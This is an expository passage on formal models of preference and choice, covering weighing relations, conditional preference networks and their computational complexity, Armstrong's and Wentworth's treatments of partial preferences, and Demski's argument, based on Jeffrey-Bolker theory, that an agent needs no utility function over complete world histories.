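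As before, a defender can redescribe the outcome as "taking the last apple" to restore a fixed ordering. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that some redescription will always succeed. If the description of every option includes the whole situation in which the agent chooses, no option occurs twice, so no two choices can conflict. But the resulting ordering only repeats the list of choices, so it predicts nothing about a new menu. Like the weighing relation, "taking the last apple" is more useful because it picks out the one feature of the menu that Erna cares about. It suggests, for example, that she would decline the last pear too.

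Dietrich and List's theory has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that if "being this apple on this menu" counts as a property, a weighing relation can represent any pattern of choices. The theory therefore rules out nothing unless someone restricts which properties count.

Properties that depend on the menu can also account for cyclical choices. In an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, an agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List stipulate that these options produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Based on welfare alone, the agent should prevent the considerable impairment rather than cure the illness, and the slight impairment rather than the considerable one. But letting someone die to spare other people a very slight impairment seems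 disrespectful, so the agent should cure the illness rather than prevent the slight impairment. No ranking of the three options fits all these verdicts. A transitive weighing relation can fit them if it ranks every list of properties containing "disrespectful" below every list without it, because preventing the slight impairment has that property only when curing the illness is also possible.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

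In their work on moral theories, Dietrich and List replace the properties that motivate an agent with the properties that a theory treats as morally relevant. A theory's verdicts specify which options are permissible in each situation, while its reasons specify which properties matter and how they weigh against one another. Dietrich and List argue that two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons.

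Ethical egoism, which recommends that everyone pursue their own interests, is one example. A theorist can write it with names, so that Anna's welfare is what matters when Anna chooses and Ben's welfare is what matters when Ben chooses, or with one property that matters for everybody, "my own welfare". The two versions permit the same options in every situation, but people need to know different things to apply them. If Anna forgot who she was, she could follow the version with "my own welfare" but not the version with names.

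The philosopher Derek Parfit made a much more ambitious claim of this kind when he argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree in what they recommend, like climbers going up the same mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List think such agreement is possible in principle, whether or not Parfit was right about these three.

Dietrich and List compare the situation to science, where rival theories may predict the same observations. Someone who wants only predictions doesn't need to choose between such theories, and the philosopher Jamie Dreier similarly thinks that little is at stake between moral theories with the same verdicts. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about why an act is right should disagree. The egoism example shows fairly clearly that someone who has learned every verdict could still miss how a theory reaches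 them, just as the two summing programs produce the same outputs in different ways.

Knowing the reasons can also help people resolve disagreements. A policy maker who thinks only about cheap oil might prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy, and might change her mind once war starts to matter to her. If two people know only each other's rankings and have already shared all their information, they can do little more than look for a compromise. If they also know the reasons, they can find out whether they attend to different properties or give the same properties different weights. Dietrich and List expect discussion to help in the first case, but leave open how far it can change the weights.

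### Attributes and reasons

Other researchers had already derived preferences from the characteristics of things. The economist Kelvin Lancaster did so for consumer goods in 1966, and the philosopher Philip Pettit discussed how preferences depend on properties in 1991. In 2009, de Jongh and Liu proposed ranking properties by priority, so that an agent prefers whichever of two alternatives has the most important property they don't share. If health comes before sweetness, their rule gives the diner's ordering when both matter to her. De Jongh and Liu would have to change the priorities to change her preferences, whereas Dietrich and List change only which properties she attends to.

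The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls the theory a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts already use to represent each alternative as a list of attributes and rank the lists. Dietrich and List add the idea that the relevant attributes can change with the situation. Schwarz points out that menu-dependence doesn't require this addition, and Erna's case supports his point, since the same two properties mattered to her throughout.

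The addition is meant to help with framing effects, in which people's preferences change with the description of the options. For example, the election candidates over 50 might be the same people as those with at least 25 years of political experience, yet a voter might respond to one description and not the other. The two properties then have the same extension and differ only in intension. Schwarz objects that if properties are this fine-grained, an outcome may no longer determine its list of properties, even when we know which ones the agent is attending to.

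He also asks what makes a property salient, or "selected" in his terms. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which she attends only to the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Dietrich and List could say that the selected properties are her reasons, but then they could not use selection to explain what a reason is.

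Dietrich and List treat salience as basic and leave its explanation to psychology. They suggest that a property might become salient when the agent can conceive of it, understands vividly what it involves, or pays attention to it. An experimenter could test the colour hypothesis by swapping the cups, as long as the swap didn't also change what the person attended to. They say precise predictions generally require assumptions about which states are possible, which situations produce them and how the agent weighs properties. Even one such assumption can be testable. For example, if no more than three properties are ever salient at once, no ordering can have more than eight levels (2³).

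Schwarz's umbrella example shows a larger omission, which is the agent's world-model. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but few people who carry one want it to rain. They want to stay warm and dry, and they put up with the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella. Schwarz concludes that "reason" can mean either something that ultimately matters to the agent or a fact suggesting that an option will promote what matters. The weighing relation represents only what ultimately matters. To treat rain as a reason to carry an umbrella, an agent also needs a world-model that connects rain, umbrellas and getting wet. The traveller who books a flight to Chicago to see his family likewise needs to know that the flight will take him there, and a list of properties with a ranking of their combinations does not represent that connection.

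## Goals that rank only some outcomes: conditional preference networks

Dietrich and List's weighing relation compares whole combinations of properties, but people usually give much less information when they describe what they want. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") preference. A few such preferences can rank many outcomes, but they usually leave some pairs unranked.

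### Goals, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle pointed out in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991) that if a goal is only a condition to make true, such as having bananas, an AI planning program cannot use it to choose between two plans that both achieve it, or between plans that all fail to. It would also be wrong to rank every outcome with bananas above every outcome without them. A hungry monkey that gets its bananas and then slips on a peel may be worse off than one that goes hungry and later wins the lottery.

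Wellman and Doyle's definition compares only outcomes that are otherwise the same. A condition is a goal if, whatever else is true, an outcome where the condition holds is at least as good as the matching outcome where it fails.

On this definition, whether something is a goal can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose a man likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather. If the description lists the coat and the weather separately, wearing the coat is not a goal, because its value changes with the weather. But if the description has a separate entry for "wearing a coat in dry weather", he can't put on or take off the coat on a dry day without also changing that entry. That leaves only rainy outcomes to compare, so wearing the coat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest that "I am dry" expresses the man's preference at a deeper level, which is similar to Schwarz's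 point about umbrellas.

The parts of a goal don't have to be goals either. Someone who wants a pair of shoes may have no use for a left shoe alone. Planning programs often split a compound goal into subgoals, so they can end up planning for something the agent doesn't want.

When an agent has several goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and is otherwise the same. Suppose there are n yes-or-no goals and nothing else matters. For each goal, there are three possibilities in a ranked pair: both outcomes meet it, neither does, or only the better one does. That gives 3ⁿ combinations, but 2ⁿ of them compare an outcome with itself, so the goals rank 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs. Three goals rank 19 of the 28 possible pairs, while twenty goals rank only about 0.6% of them (3.5 billion of 550 billion).

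Wellman and Doyle prove that, if every combination of features is possible, these are exactly the comparisons shared by all complete orderings that fit the goals. They treat preferences as fundamental and goals as an approximation that saves computation. But their proof also applies to an agent that has the goals and no complete ordering.

### Four rules for dinner

The raincoat preference is easier to state conditionally, as "if it is raining, a coat is better than no coat". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) builds a formal system from such statements. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents each feature of an outcome as a node. Arrows run to each feature from its parents, the features that affect which of its values the agent prefers. A table at each node gives the agent's preference among that feature's values for every combination of its parents' values.

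Suppose a diner has four rules, each of which holds other things equal:

- Fish is better than meat.
- With fish, white wine is better than red.
- With meat, red wine is better than white.
- Cake is better than fruit.

The main course is the parent of the wine, while dessert has no parents and affects nothing else.

An improving flip changes one feature to a value that the rules prefer, given the current values of its parents. Starting from meat, white wine and fruit, the diner can change the wine to red, then the meat to fish, then the wine back to white, and finally the fruit to cake. One outcome dominates another if a series of improving flips leads from the second to the first. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network, where following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, one outcome dominates another exactly when every complete ordering that satisfies the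 rules ranks the first higher.

With dessert held fixed, the rules rank all four combinations of food and wine:

fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ meat and red ≻ meat and white

The middle comparison may be surprising, because fish with the wrong wine beats meat with the right one. Both dinners have red wine, and under the first rule fish is better than meat when the wine is the same. In general, breaking a preference about a parent is worse than breaking one about a feature that depends on it. These rules don't describe a diner who would rather have meat with the right wine than fish with the wrong one.

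Adding dessert makes eight dinners and 28 pairs. Twelve pairs differ in just one feature, so the rules rank them directly. Chains of flips rank another ten, for a total of 22. (If she had wanted white wine whatever the food, her three goals would have ranked only 19.) The remaining six pairs each set a better combination of food and wine against a better dessert. Fourteen complete orderings without ties satisfy all the rules, and they disagree about every one of the six:

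| Dinner with fruit | Dinner with cake | Orderings with the fruit dinner higher | Orderings with the cake dinner higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white wine | Fish, red wine | 5 | 9 |
| Fish, white wine | Meat, red wine | 10 | 4 |
| Fish, white wine | Meat, white wine | 13 | 1 |
| Fish, red wine | Meat, red wine | 4 | 10 |
| Fish, red wine | Meat, white wine | 10 | 4 |
| Meat, red wine | Meat, white wine | 5 | 9 |

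In the first row, one dinner has the better wine and the other has the better dessert. The only improving flip from either dinner leads to fish, white wine and cake, so neither dominates the other.

### What a complete ordering adds

Many utility functions satisfy the diner's rules. For example, a function could give a dinner 4 points for fish, 2 for the wine that suits the food, and any positive number for cake. If cake is worth 1 point, fish with white wine and fruit scores 6, and fish with red wine and cake scores 5. If cake is worth 3 points, the second dinner scores 7 and ranks higher. If cake is worth 7 points, even meat with white wine and cake scores 7 and outranks fish with white wine and fruit. All three functions fit everything the diner said, but she never said how much cake matters compared with wine, so whoever chooses the number adds that information.

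In the first row, nine of the fourteen orderings rank the red wine and cake higher, but this only counts the ways of completing her ranking and isn't evidence of what she wants. A waiter might need four more yes-or-no answers to find which of the fourteen is hers, if any is, since three answers can distinguish only eight possibilities. Calling the unranked dinners equally good would also add information she hasn't given, as it would have for the buyer who couldn't rank houses A and D.

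An agent can always choose something without having a complete preference ordering. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) models this with two relations. The first contains the rankings that the agent finds easy or obvious, and it can have gaps. The second records what the agent chooses from each pair of options, and it is complete but need not be transitive. The choices must respect the easy rankings. If the kitchen offers only the two dinners in the first row, the diner will order one of them, but her order doesn't show that she had a preference before she was asked.

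Goals in software design also leave some outcomes unranked. Software designers use "goal model" to mean a diagram of the ways a system could meet its users' goals. Liaskos, McIlraith and Mylopoulos (2009), in *Representing and Reasoning with Preference Requirements Using Goals*, describe a hospital unit for elderly patients in which a nurse must respond to calls. The system can alert the nurse through loudspeakers or earphones, and the nurse can sometimes talk to the patient remotely instead of visiting. Every route through the diagram meets the main goal, but nurses who dislike talking remotely may rank the routes differently from managers who care most about keeping patients happy. Liaskos and colleagues therefore add each group's priorities separately, as weighted preferences, before their program looks for the best plan.

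This supports only part of the claim that orderings come from goal models. The diner's rules generate 22 comparisons that she never had to store, but a complete ordering would need another source.

### Finding the best dinner

If a network is acyclic and its tables contain no ties, an agent can find its best outcome in one sweep. It gives each feature without parents its preferred value, then follows the arrows to the other features, choosing the value it prefers for each given the values already chosen for its parents. The diner chooses fish, white wine and cake. If the kitchen runs out of fish, she sets the main course to meat and chooses the rest the same way, ending up with red wine and cake. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features.

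Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that displays medical records in this way. In their example, a record has six parts, including a CT scan, two X-rays and a doctor's notes, and can be laid out in 432 ways. When a viewer enlarges one quarter of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice and goes through the other parts, choosing how to display each without having to rank the 432 layouts. It might then show the newer X-ray without extra processing and shorten the notes.

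### Comparing two other dinners

The sweep doesn't help if a restaurant offers only two set menus and neither is the diner's ideal. To find out whether her goals rank one above the other, she has to look for a series of improving flips from one to the other. This is easy in a small network, but in a large one the search can be very long, partly because the same feature may have to change several times.

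In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a man prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. Starting from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, he can change to a black jacket, then a white shirt, then black trousers, then a red shirt. Each change is an improvement, even though the shirt ends up red again. He could have reached the same outfit without changing his shirt, but in some networks a feature has to change back and forth because other features can improve only while it has a particular value.

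For yes-or-no features, Boutilier and colleagues prove a limit on these changes. In a series with no unnecessary changes, the number of times a feature changes is at most one more than the total number of changes in the features that directly depend on it. If 20 features form a chain, the last changes at most once, the one before it at most twice, and so on, for a total of at most 210 changes. If each feature instead affects the next two, the limit allows more than 46,000. A particular comparison may need far fewer, but the agent may not know that in advance.

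How hard it is to compare two outcomes depends on the shape of the network. When features are yes-or-no and each has a limited number of parents, the time needed grows with the square of the number of features if the network is a tree. In some other acyclic networks the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Boutilier and colleagues left the general acyclic case open.

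Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that deciding whether one outcome beats another is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with cycles. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Every known method for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponentially long. Their proof uses the similarity between an improving flip and an action in a plan, since each flip changes one feature and is available only when certain other features have the right values. One outcome beats another if some plan made of these flips leads from the second to the first.

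Cycles can arise from ordinary preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but also white wine with fish and fish with white wine. The preferred wine depends on the dish and the preferred dish depends on the wine, so no acyclic network can represent these preferences. The diner prefers either matching meal to either mismatched one, but the goals don't rank the two matching meals against each other. An architect who wants a tower and nave in the same style, but doesn't mind which style, has preferences of the same form.

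A cycle can also make the rules contradictory. Suppose someone wants wine that suits the food but food that doesn't suit the wine. Starting from fish and white wine, she can improve the meal by switching to meat, then to red wine, then to fish, and then back to white wine. Her rules therefore imply that the first meal is better than itself, so no ordering can satisfy them. Acyclic networks never have this problem. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that detecting such a contradiction in networks in general is also PSPACE-complete.

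So a bounded agent may know what it would most like and still be unable to compare two second-best outcomes. More computation might close this gap, unlike the six gaps in the diner's ranking, but it could not do so if the agent's utilities were uncomputable.

### A cheaper question

An agent can often settle for checking whether its goals allow it to rank A above B, which is easier than checking whether they require it to. Boutilier and colleagues call this an ordering query and give a quick test for it in acyclic networks. The agent looks for a feature that differs between A and B while every feature that affects it, directly or indirectly, is the same in both. If A has the preferred value of that feature, some complete ordering that satisfies the goals ranks A above B, so B cannot dominate A.

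The test sometimes misses a permitted ranking. Suppose another diner prefers meat to fish. She wants fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. She wants white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable. Her rules rank 27 of the 28 pairs of meals. They don't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first meal breaks her rules about soup and wine, while the second breaks only her more important rule about the main course. Her goals allow either ranking, but the test finds only the one that puts the meat first.

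This matters little for sorting. For any two different outcomes, the test allows at least one ranking, and Boutilier and colleagues prove that an agent can combine the results to sort any list of outcomes so that none falls below one it dominates. With n features and m outcomes, the work grows roughly in proportion to nm². An online shop could use this method to sort its products for a customer without learning the customer's complete ordering.

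An agent can then take the first outcome on the list and be sure that no other outcome on it is better according to its goals. So it can choose sensibly without being able to tell whether one given outcome dominates another. But it won't know whether the first outcome is better than the second according to its goals, or whether the two could have been listed in either order. That matters if the diner already has one set menu and the waiter offers to swap it for the other for £5, because she can't tell from the sorted list whether the swap would be an improvement.

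### Armstrong's partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the comparisons people make in their heads, rather than from rules written down in advance like the diner's. *Partial preferences and models* (Armstrong, 2019) describes someone wondering whether to walk or run home. She might think about how tired she is and how she would look if she ran, which are the foreground variables. She ignores background variables, such as Sweden's GDP and the Voyager 2 spacecraft's distance from Earth. She has a partial preference for running if she judges that, with the background held fixed, a world where she runs is better than one where she walks.

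This is close to a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, but Armstrong requires only that the background stay within a reasonable range. The person in the example would probably choose differently if Voyager 2 were about to land on her head. In a CP-net, she would have to list the spacecraft as a parent of her choice, along with every other unlikely thing that could change her mind. Armstrong's version is more realistic, but it doesn't specify what she prefers outside the normal range. He acknowledges that people's ideas of what belongs in the background are implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

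Armstrong soon replaced this definition with a preorder, a ranking that allows ties and can leave some outcomes uncompared. He revised it again in *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019), which pairs each better world with one worse world. For instance, it pairs a world where someone gets a chocolate ice cream with an otherwise identical one where he gets a kick in the groin. A reader asked how this could represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since each world with an apple has only one partner.

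Armstrong suggests discovering such preferences by asking people about short hypothetical situations. In an example from *Simple and composite partial preferences*, someone asked whether to sacrifice a life to save an object might judge that a life is never worth less than a thing with only sentimental value, or that a relic that millions have worshipped is worth more than even ten lives. A person might agree with whichever judgement the question brought to mind, so one person's answers can conflict.

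Armstrong wants to combine all these preferences into one utility function. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises his procedure, which sorts the preferences into levels, with preferences about the world below preferences about what to prefer. It then combines them from the highest level down, and each level can change how the procedure treats the next. For example, a woman's wish to care less about status might reduce the weight of her wish for a bigger car.

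The procedure needs assumptions that the person's comparisons don't supply. Suppose she ranks four worlds A, B, C and D from worst to best, and X, Y and Z from worst to best, but never compares worlds across the two groups. A method discussed under *Toy model piece #1* (July 2019) spaces the utilities in each group evenly around zero, so D gets 3 and Z gets 2, which makes D better than Z.

A reader then added two near-copies of X, each differing by the position of one atom, and supposed that she ranked both slightly below X. The second group now has five worlds, so the same spacing gives Z a utility of 4, and Z overtakes D even though she hasn't changed her mind about either. The reply was that the method weights all preferences equally, so it can't represent extremely weak preferences like these. But equal weighting is an assumption about how much each comparison matters. Centring both groups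 on zero is also an assumption, and it determines how D compares with Z without asking her.

Armstrong accepts that he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering an existing one. This makes his assumptions easier to defend, because he can judge them by whether they lead to acceptable results. It also means the finished function is not evidence that the person had a complete ordering beforehand.

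### A group that must agree

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested a way to model preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Replying to a critic who had argued that people have no unique set of values, he agreed that human values are probably a partial order, but said that one can treat a partial order as a set of complete ones. A person is then like a group of utility maximisers, and prefers A to B only when every member does.

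Two members are enough to represent the diner's preferences. One gives cake 1 point and the other gives it 7, and both give fish 4 points and a suitable wine 2. They agree on all 22 pairs that her rules rank and disagree on the other six, so together they preserve her whole ordering, as Aumann's sets of utility functions do.

If the group accepts a swap only when every member gains, a dealer also can't trade it back to where it started, as he did with the stamp collector, because each swap leaves every member better off. If the diner has already ordered fish with white wine and fruit, she will refuse to swap it for fish with red wine and cake, but she would also refuse the reverse swap if she had ordered the second meal. No single utility function would require her to refuse both swaps.

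But the group doesn't have to correspond to anything in the diner's mind. All fourteen orderings together give the same preferences as the two members above, so we can't tell from her preferences how many members the group has or how each one ranks the outcomes. The representation also leaves out her rules. If she decided that red wine goes better with fish, she could change one row of her CP-net and work out the new rankings. Someone who had only the two members' complete rankings, without the points behind them, would need to be told which comparisons had changed.

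Unanimity also doesn't determine what she should order when she hasn't chosen yet and the members disagree on how to rank the only two menus available. She could average their scores, which would make cake worth 4 points, but then she would be following a single utility function again. That function would rank fish with red wine and cake above fish with white wine and fruit, by 8 points to 6, because of a weight for cake that didn't come from her goals.

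## Valuing events without a utility function over worlds: Demski's button

The diner had only eight dinners to compare, so a short table could list a utility for each. Decision theorists often work with much larger outcomes, the largest being complete histories of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent doesn't need a utility function over such histories, because it can directly value smaller things, such as whether an event happens. He calls the case orthodox because he keeps most of expected utility theory, including probabilities and averages.

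### Reductive utility

Demski's target is a view he calls reductive utility, which combines three claims:

- The possible worlds that a rational agent has beliefs about are, more or less, possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A utility function from these worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- That function is computable.

The first claim is that a list of basic facts, such as the position and momentum of every particle, determines everything else about a world. Under the second claim, an agent can care about things it will never observe, but only if they follow from the list. If it cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a way to identify beautiful things from facts about the particles. The third claim, as Demski defines it, requires a program that takes a description of a world and a margin of error, prints a number within that margin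 of the world's utility, and stops.

People often pursue things they can't evaluate. A chess player, for example, can see that winning a rook improves her chances without being able to work out whether she now has a forced win. This is a reason to doubt the third claim, which can seem obvious because an agent has to use its utilities in calculations, and it is hard to see how part of a brain could evaluate an uncomputable function.

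Demski had come across reductive utility only in conversation and admits he may be attacking a straw man. He later added that he had really wanted to make three separate points, and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration".

### A button with no deadline

In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it waits forever, it gets −10 instead of 10. This is a version of the procrastination paradox.

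A history of this world is an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the button is pressed and 0 on every other day. Suppose a program is meant to compute the utility of any history to within 1. Given the history with no press, it must print a number near −10 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. If the press instead comes on day 1,001, the first 1,000 digits are the same, so the program prints the same number, but the right answer is 10. A program that keeps reading until it finds a 1 avoids this mistake, but it never stops if the button is never pressed.

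The same reasoning applies to any computable utility function. The program reads only part of a history before it answers, so the rest can't make much difference. Some preferences about an endless future meet this condition. If a press is worth 10 on the first day and half as much on each later day, and never pressing is worth 0, a program that has read 20 zeros can print 0 and be wrong by at most 0.00001.

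One could try to make Demski's utility computable by starting each history with a digit that records whether the button is ever pressed, so that the program needs to read only that digit. But the agent never observes this digit, since it sees only whether it has pressed the button so far. The new format also allows strings that describe no possible history, such as a 1 followed by only zeros.

### Updating a value day by day

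Demski's alternative is to give the agent a probability that it will ever press the button and let it update that probability over time. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for "never", 1/4 for a press on the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third, and so on. After n days without a press, the days still to come have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while "never" still has 1/2. The chance of a later press is therefore

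(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

If this chance is p, the situation is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of a later press | Value of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent can compute every number in this table without evaluating any complete history, and it can use these numbers to decide what to do. On the first day, pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth −3.33, so the agent presses the button.

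A defender of utility functions could say that this agent still has one, defined on two outcomes, with "pressed at some time" worth 10 and "never pressed" worth −10. That function is trivially computable, and all the difficulty is in computing the probabilities. This defense works for the example as it stands. But if the agent also cares a little about how each day goes, the two outcomes leave out some of what matters to it, and outcomes that include everything that matters are complete histories again.

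### Desirability without final outcomes

The theory behind the calculation comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms. Jeffrey starts with events, which are anything the agent can think of as happening or not happening, such as "it rains" or "I press the button today". If A and B are events, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Each event that the agent considers possible has a probability P and a desirability U. If A and B can't both happen, then

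U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

So the desirability of an event is the average desirability of the ways it could happen, weighted by how likely each is. The agent's values for the button satisfy this rule. Before the first day, a press that day has probability 1/4 and desirability 10, while no press that day has probability 3/4 and desirability −3.33. The weighted average is 0, which is the value of the situation before the first day.

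Broome (1990) uses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends, to explain why Jeffrey doesn't separate outcomes from gambles in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown. Suppose a swim without cramp is worth 10, a cramp she survives is worth 0, and drowning is worth −1,000. If she has a 1% chance of drowning when she gets cramp, swimming and getting cramp is worth −10. If she has a 5% chance of cramp, the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. If she learns that a lifeguard will be there and that she can't drown, its value rises to 9.5, although she wants the same things as before.

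Drowning can itself be broken down further. Bolker's axioms require that every event can be split into smaller ones, so no event is a complete world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can always split an event according to how some coin would land. Demski allows that worlds might exist, as events that specify everything, but in his view agents can do without them because they can always imagine adding another detail.

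Demski also likes the theory because it starts from what the agent can think about. It can attach values to tables and chairs as directly as to quarks, and it doesn't need to define a table in terms of quarks first. (This matters a good deal if its physics later changes.)

### The ordering in Bolker's theorem

Bolker's theorem does not take desirabilities as given. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, he starts from a complete, transitive and continuous preference ordering, in this case over events, and constructs the numbers from it. He needs two further axioms:

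- Averaging: if A and B can't both happen and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is just as good as each.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good and exclude each other. If adding a better or worse third event C to each leaves them equally good, then adding any other event that excludes both must do so too.

Averaging is easy to accept because "A or B" can come true only if A or B does. Impartiality tests whether A and B are equally likely. If C is better than both and B is less likely than A, then "B or C" gives a higher chance of C and should rank above "A or C". But this explanation already relies on expected utility. Jeffrey acknowledged this, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome finds impartiality no worse in this respect than one of Savage's axioms.

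Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because it combines events using only the probabilities they already have. The probabilities in a lottery are stipulated, so an agent that ranks every lottery may have to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, even though it knows one can't. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent can keep its actual beliefs about what causes what.

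But dropping these gambles has a cost. Bolker proved that the ordering usually fails to determine the probabilities, or even the desirabilities up to scale and zero point. The button illustrates this. Multiply the probability of every history with a press by 1.5 and halve the probability of "never", then change the desirabilities to match:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever pressing | 1/2 | 3/4 |
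| Value of pressing | 10 | 5 |
| Value of never pressing | −10 | −15 |
| Value at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Value after one day without a press | −3.33 | −3 |
| Value after two days without a press | −6 | −6.43 |

These agents rank all events the same way, and continue to as the days pass, but the second is more confident that it will press the button and assigns lower values both to pressing it and to never pressing it. They would disagree about a gamble in which both accepted that a fair coin would decide whether the button is ever pressed. The first agent would find this gamble exactly as good as the situation at the start, while the second would value it at −5 and refuse it. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require agents to rank gambles whose odds are stipulated in this way.

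This is a more serious loss of information than in the example of the two house buyers, whose rankings differed as soon as house D came on the market. The ordering here already covers every event that the agents consider possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lack of uniqueness may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored the theory, since they want to read beliefs off preferences. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey gets this right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to fix what someone believes. He suggests adding conditions on the agent's beliefs about which events are more likely. (Broome notes that the ordering does fix the probabilities if desirability has no upper or lower limit.)

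One can also start with the numbers, as Easwaran does. A reply to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of Jeffrey's approach, proposes taking the averaging rule for desirability as an axiom, together with the ordinary axioms of probability, so that the ordering follows from the numbers. The reply adds that a representation theorem doesn't show whether the ordering or the numbers are more basic.

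### News and choices

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's own acts are events with probabilities, and their desirability measures how welcome the news of them would be. Choosing acts by their desirability can seem to lead to bad choices. Broome describes two self-interested twins in a prisoner's dilemma who think very much alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. Suppose each twin is 90% sure that her sister will do whatever she does. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet neither twin can influence the other, and whatever her sister does, each twin does better by being nasty.

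Broome thinks this is a weakness only if the theory is supposed to tell people what to do. The theory gives a sensible answer as an account of how good things are, because a twin who learned that she was going to be nice would have reason to be pleased. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates Jeffrey's way of representing beliefs and values from the rule for choosing an act, so a causal rule can use the same events.

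The falling values in Demski's example also reflect news about the agent. A day without a press is only evidence that the agent will never press the button, and doesn't stop it from doing so tomorrow. This doesn't affect Demski's conclusion about the first day, since pressing at once secures the 10, the highest possible value.

### Coherence that a bounded agent can manage

A bounded agent can't satisfy Jeffrey's rule exactly for every event it can describe, because it would have to know every logical relation between those events, including unproved ones. Demski therefore prefers to base his view on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi can reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, but exact coherence would require 0% or 100%, because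 the digit follows logically from the definition of pi.

Logical induction replaces exact coherence with resistance to betting strategies. Traders are programs that can bet at the agent's current probabilities and must work out their bets reasonably quickly. The agent's probabilities are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader may win a few bets on digits of pi that the agent hasn't checked. But if some quick method would keep winning, the agent must eventually adjust its probabilities so that it stops working.

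Demski extends this to values. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to press or not press the button this week, and it values the two possibilities at 10 and −6. Their average is 2, but it values its overall situation at 5. If it traded contracts that paid out its eventual utility, someone could sell it the whole contract for 5. They could then pay it 5 for the part that pays out if it presses the button, and charge it 3 to take over the part that pays out if it doesn't. The agent would be left with no contract and 3 poorer. To prevent this, it only has to make those three values consistent.

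Demski says that in this version the agent doesn't need a utility function. It treats its utility as a single uncertain quantity and keeps estimates of that quantity under various conditions. It may revise these estimates in any way that doesn't leave it too easy to exploit. This suits a bounded agent much better than exact coherence, because the agent can leave a mistake alone until it can find it with little computation. But the guarantees concern the long run, so an agent may still have badly inconsistent values when it has to make a particular decision.

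An agent that can't be exploited can still act badly. In a variant of the button problem, a press is worth 10 on the first day, 15 on the second and 17.5 on the third, with each further day halving the remaining distance to 20. An agent that is confident it will press the button tomorrow has a reason to wait today. Tomorrow it can have the same confidence and wait again, and if it waits forever it gets −10. Demski accepts that an agent based on logical induction could do this. No finite number of days without a press proves that the agent will never press the button, and logical induction doesn't guarantee that beliefs about such questions become correct. He thinks people might strongly object if a system they built did this, and that the system would need some kind of feedback from them to avoid the mistake.

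### Can the agent always compute the update?

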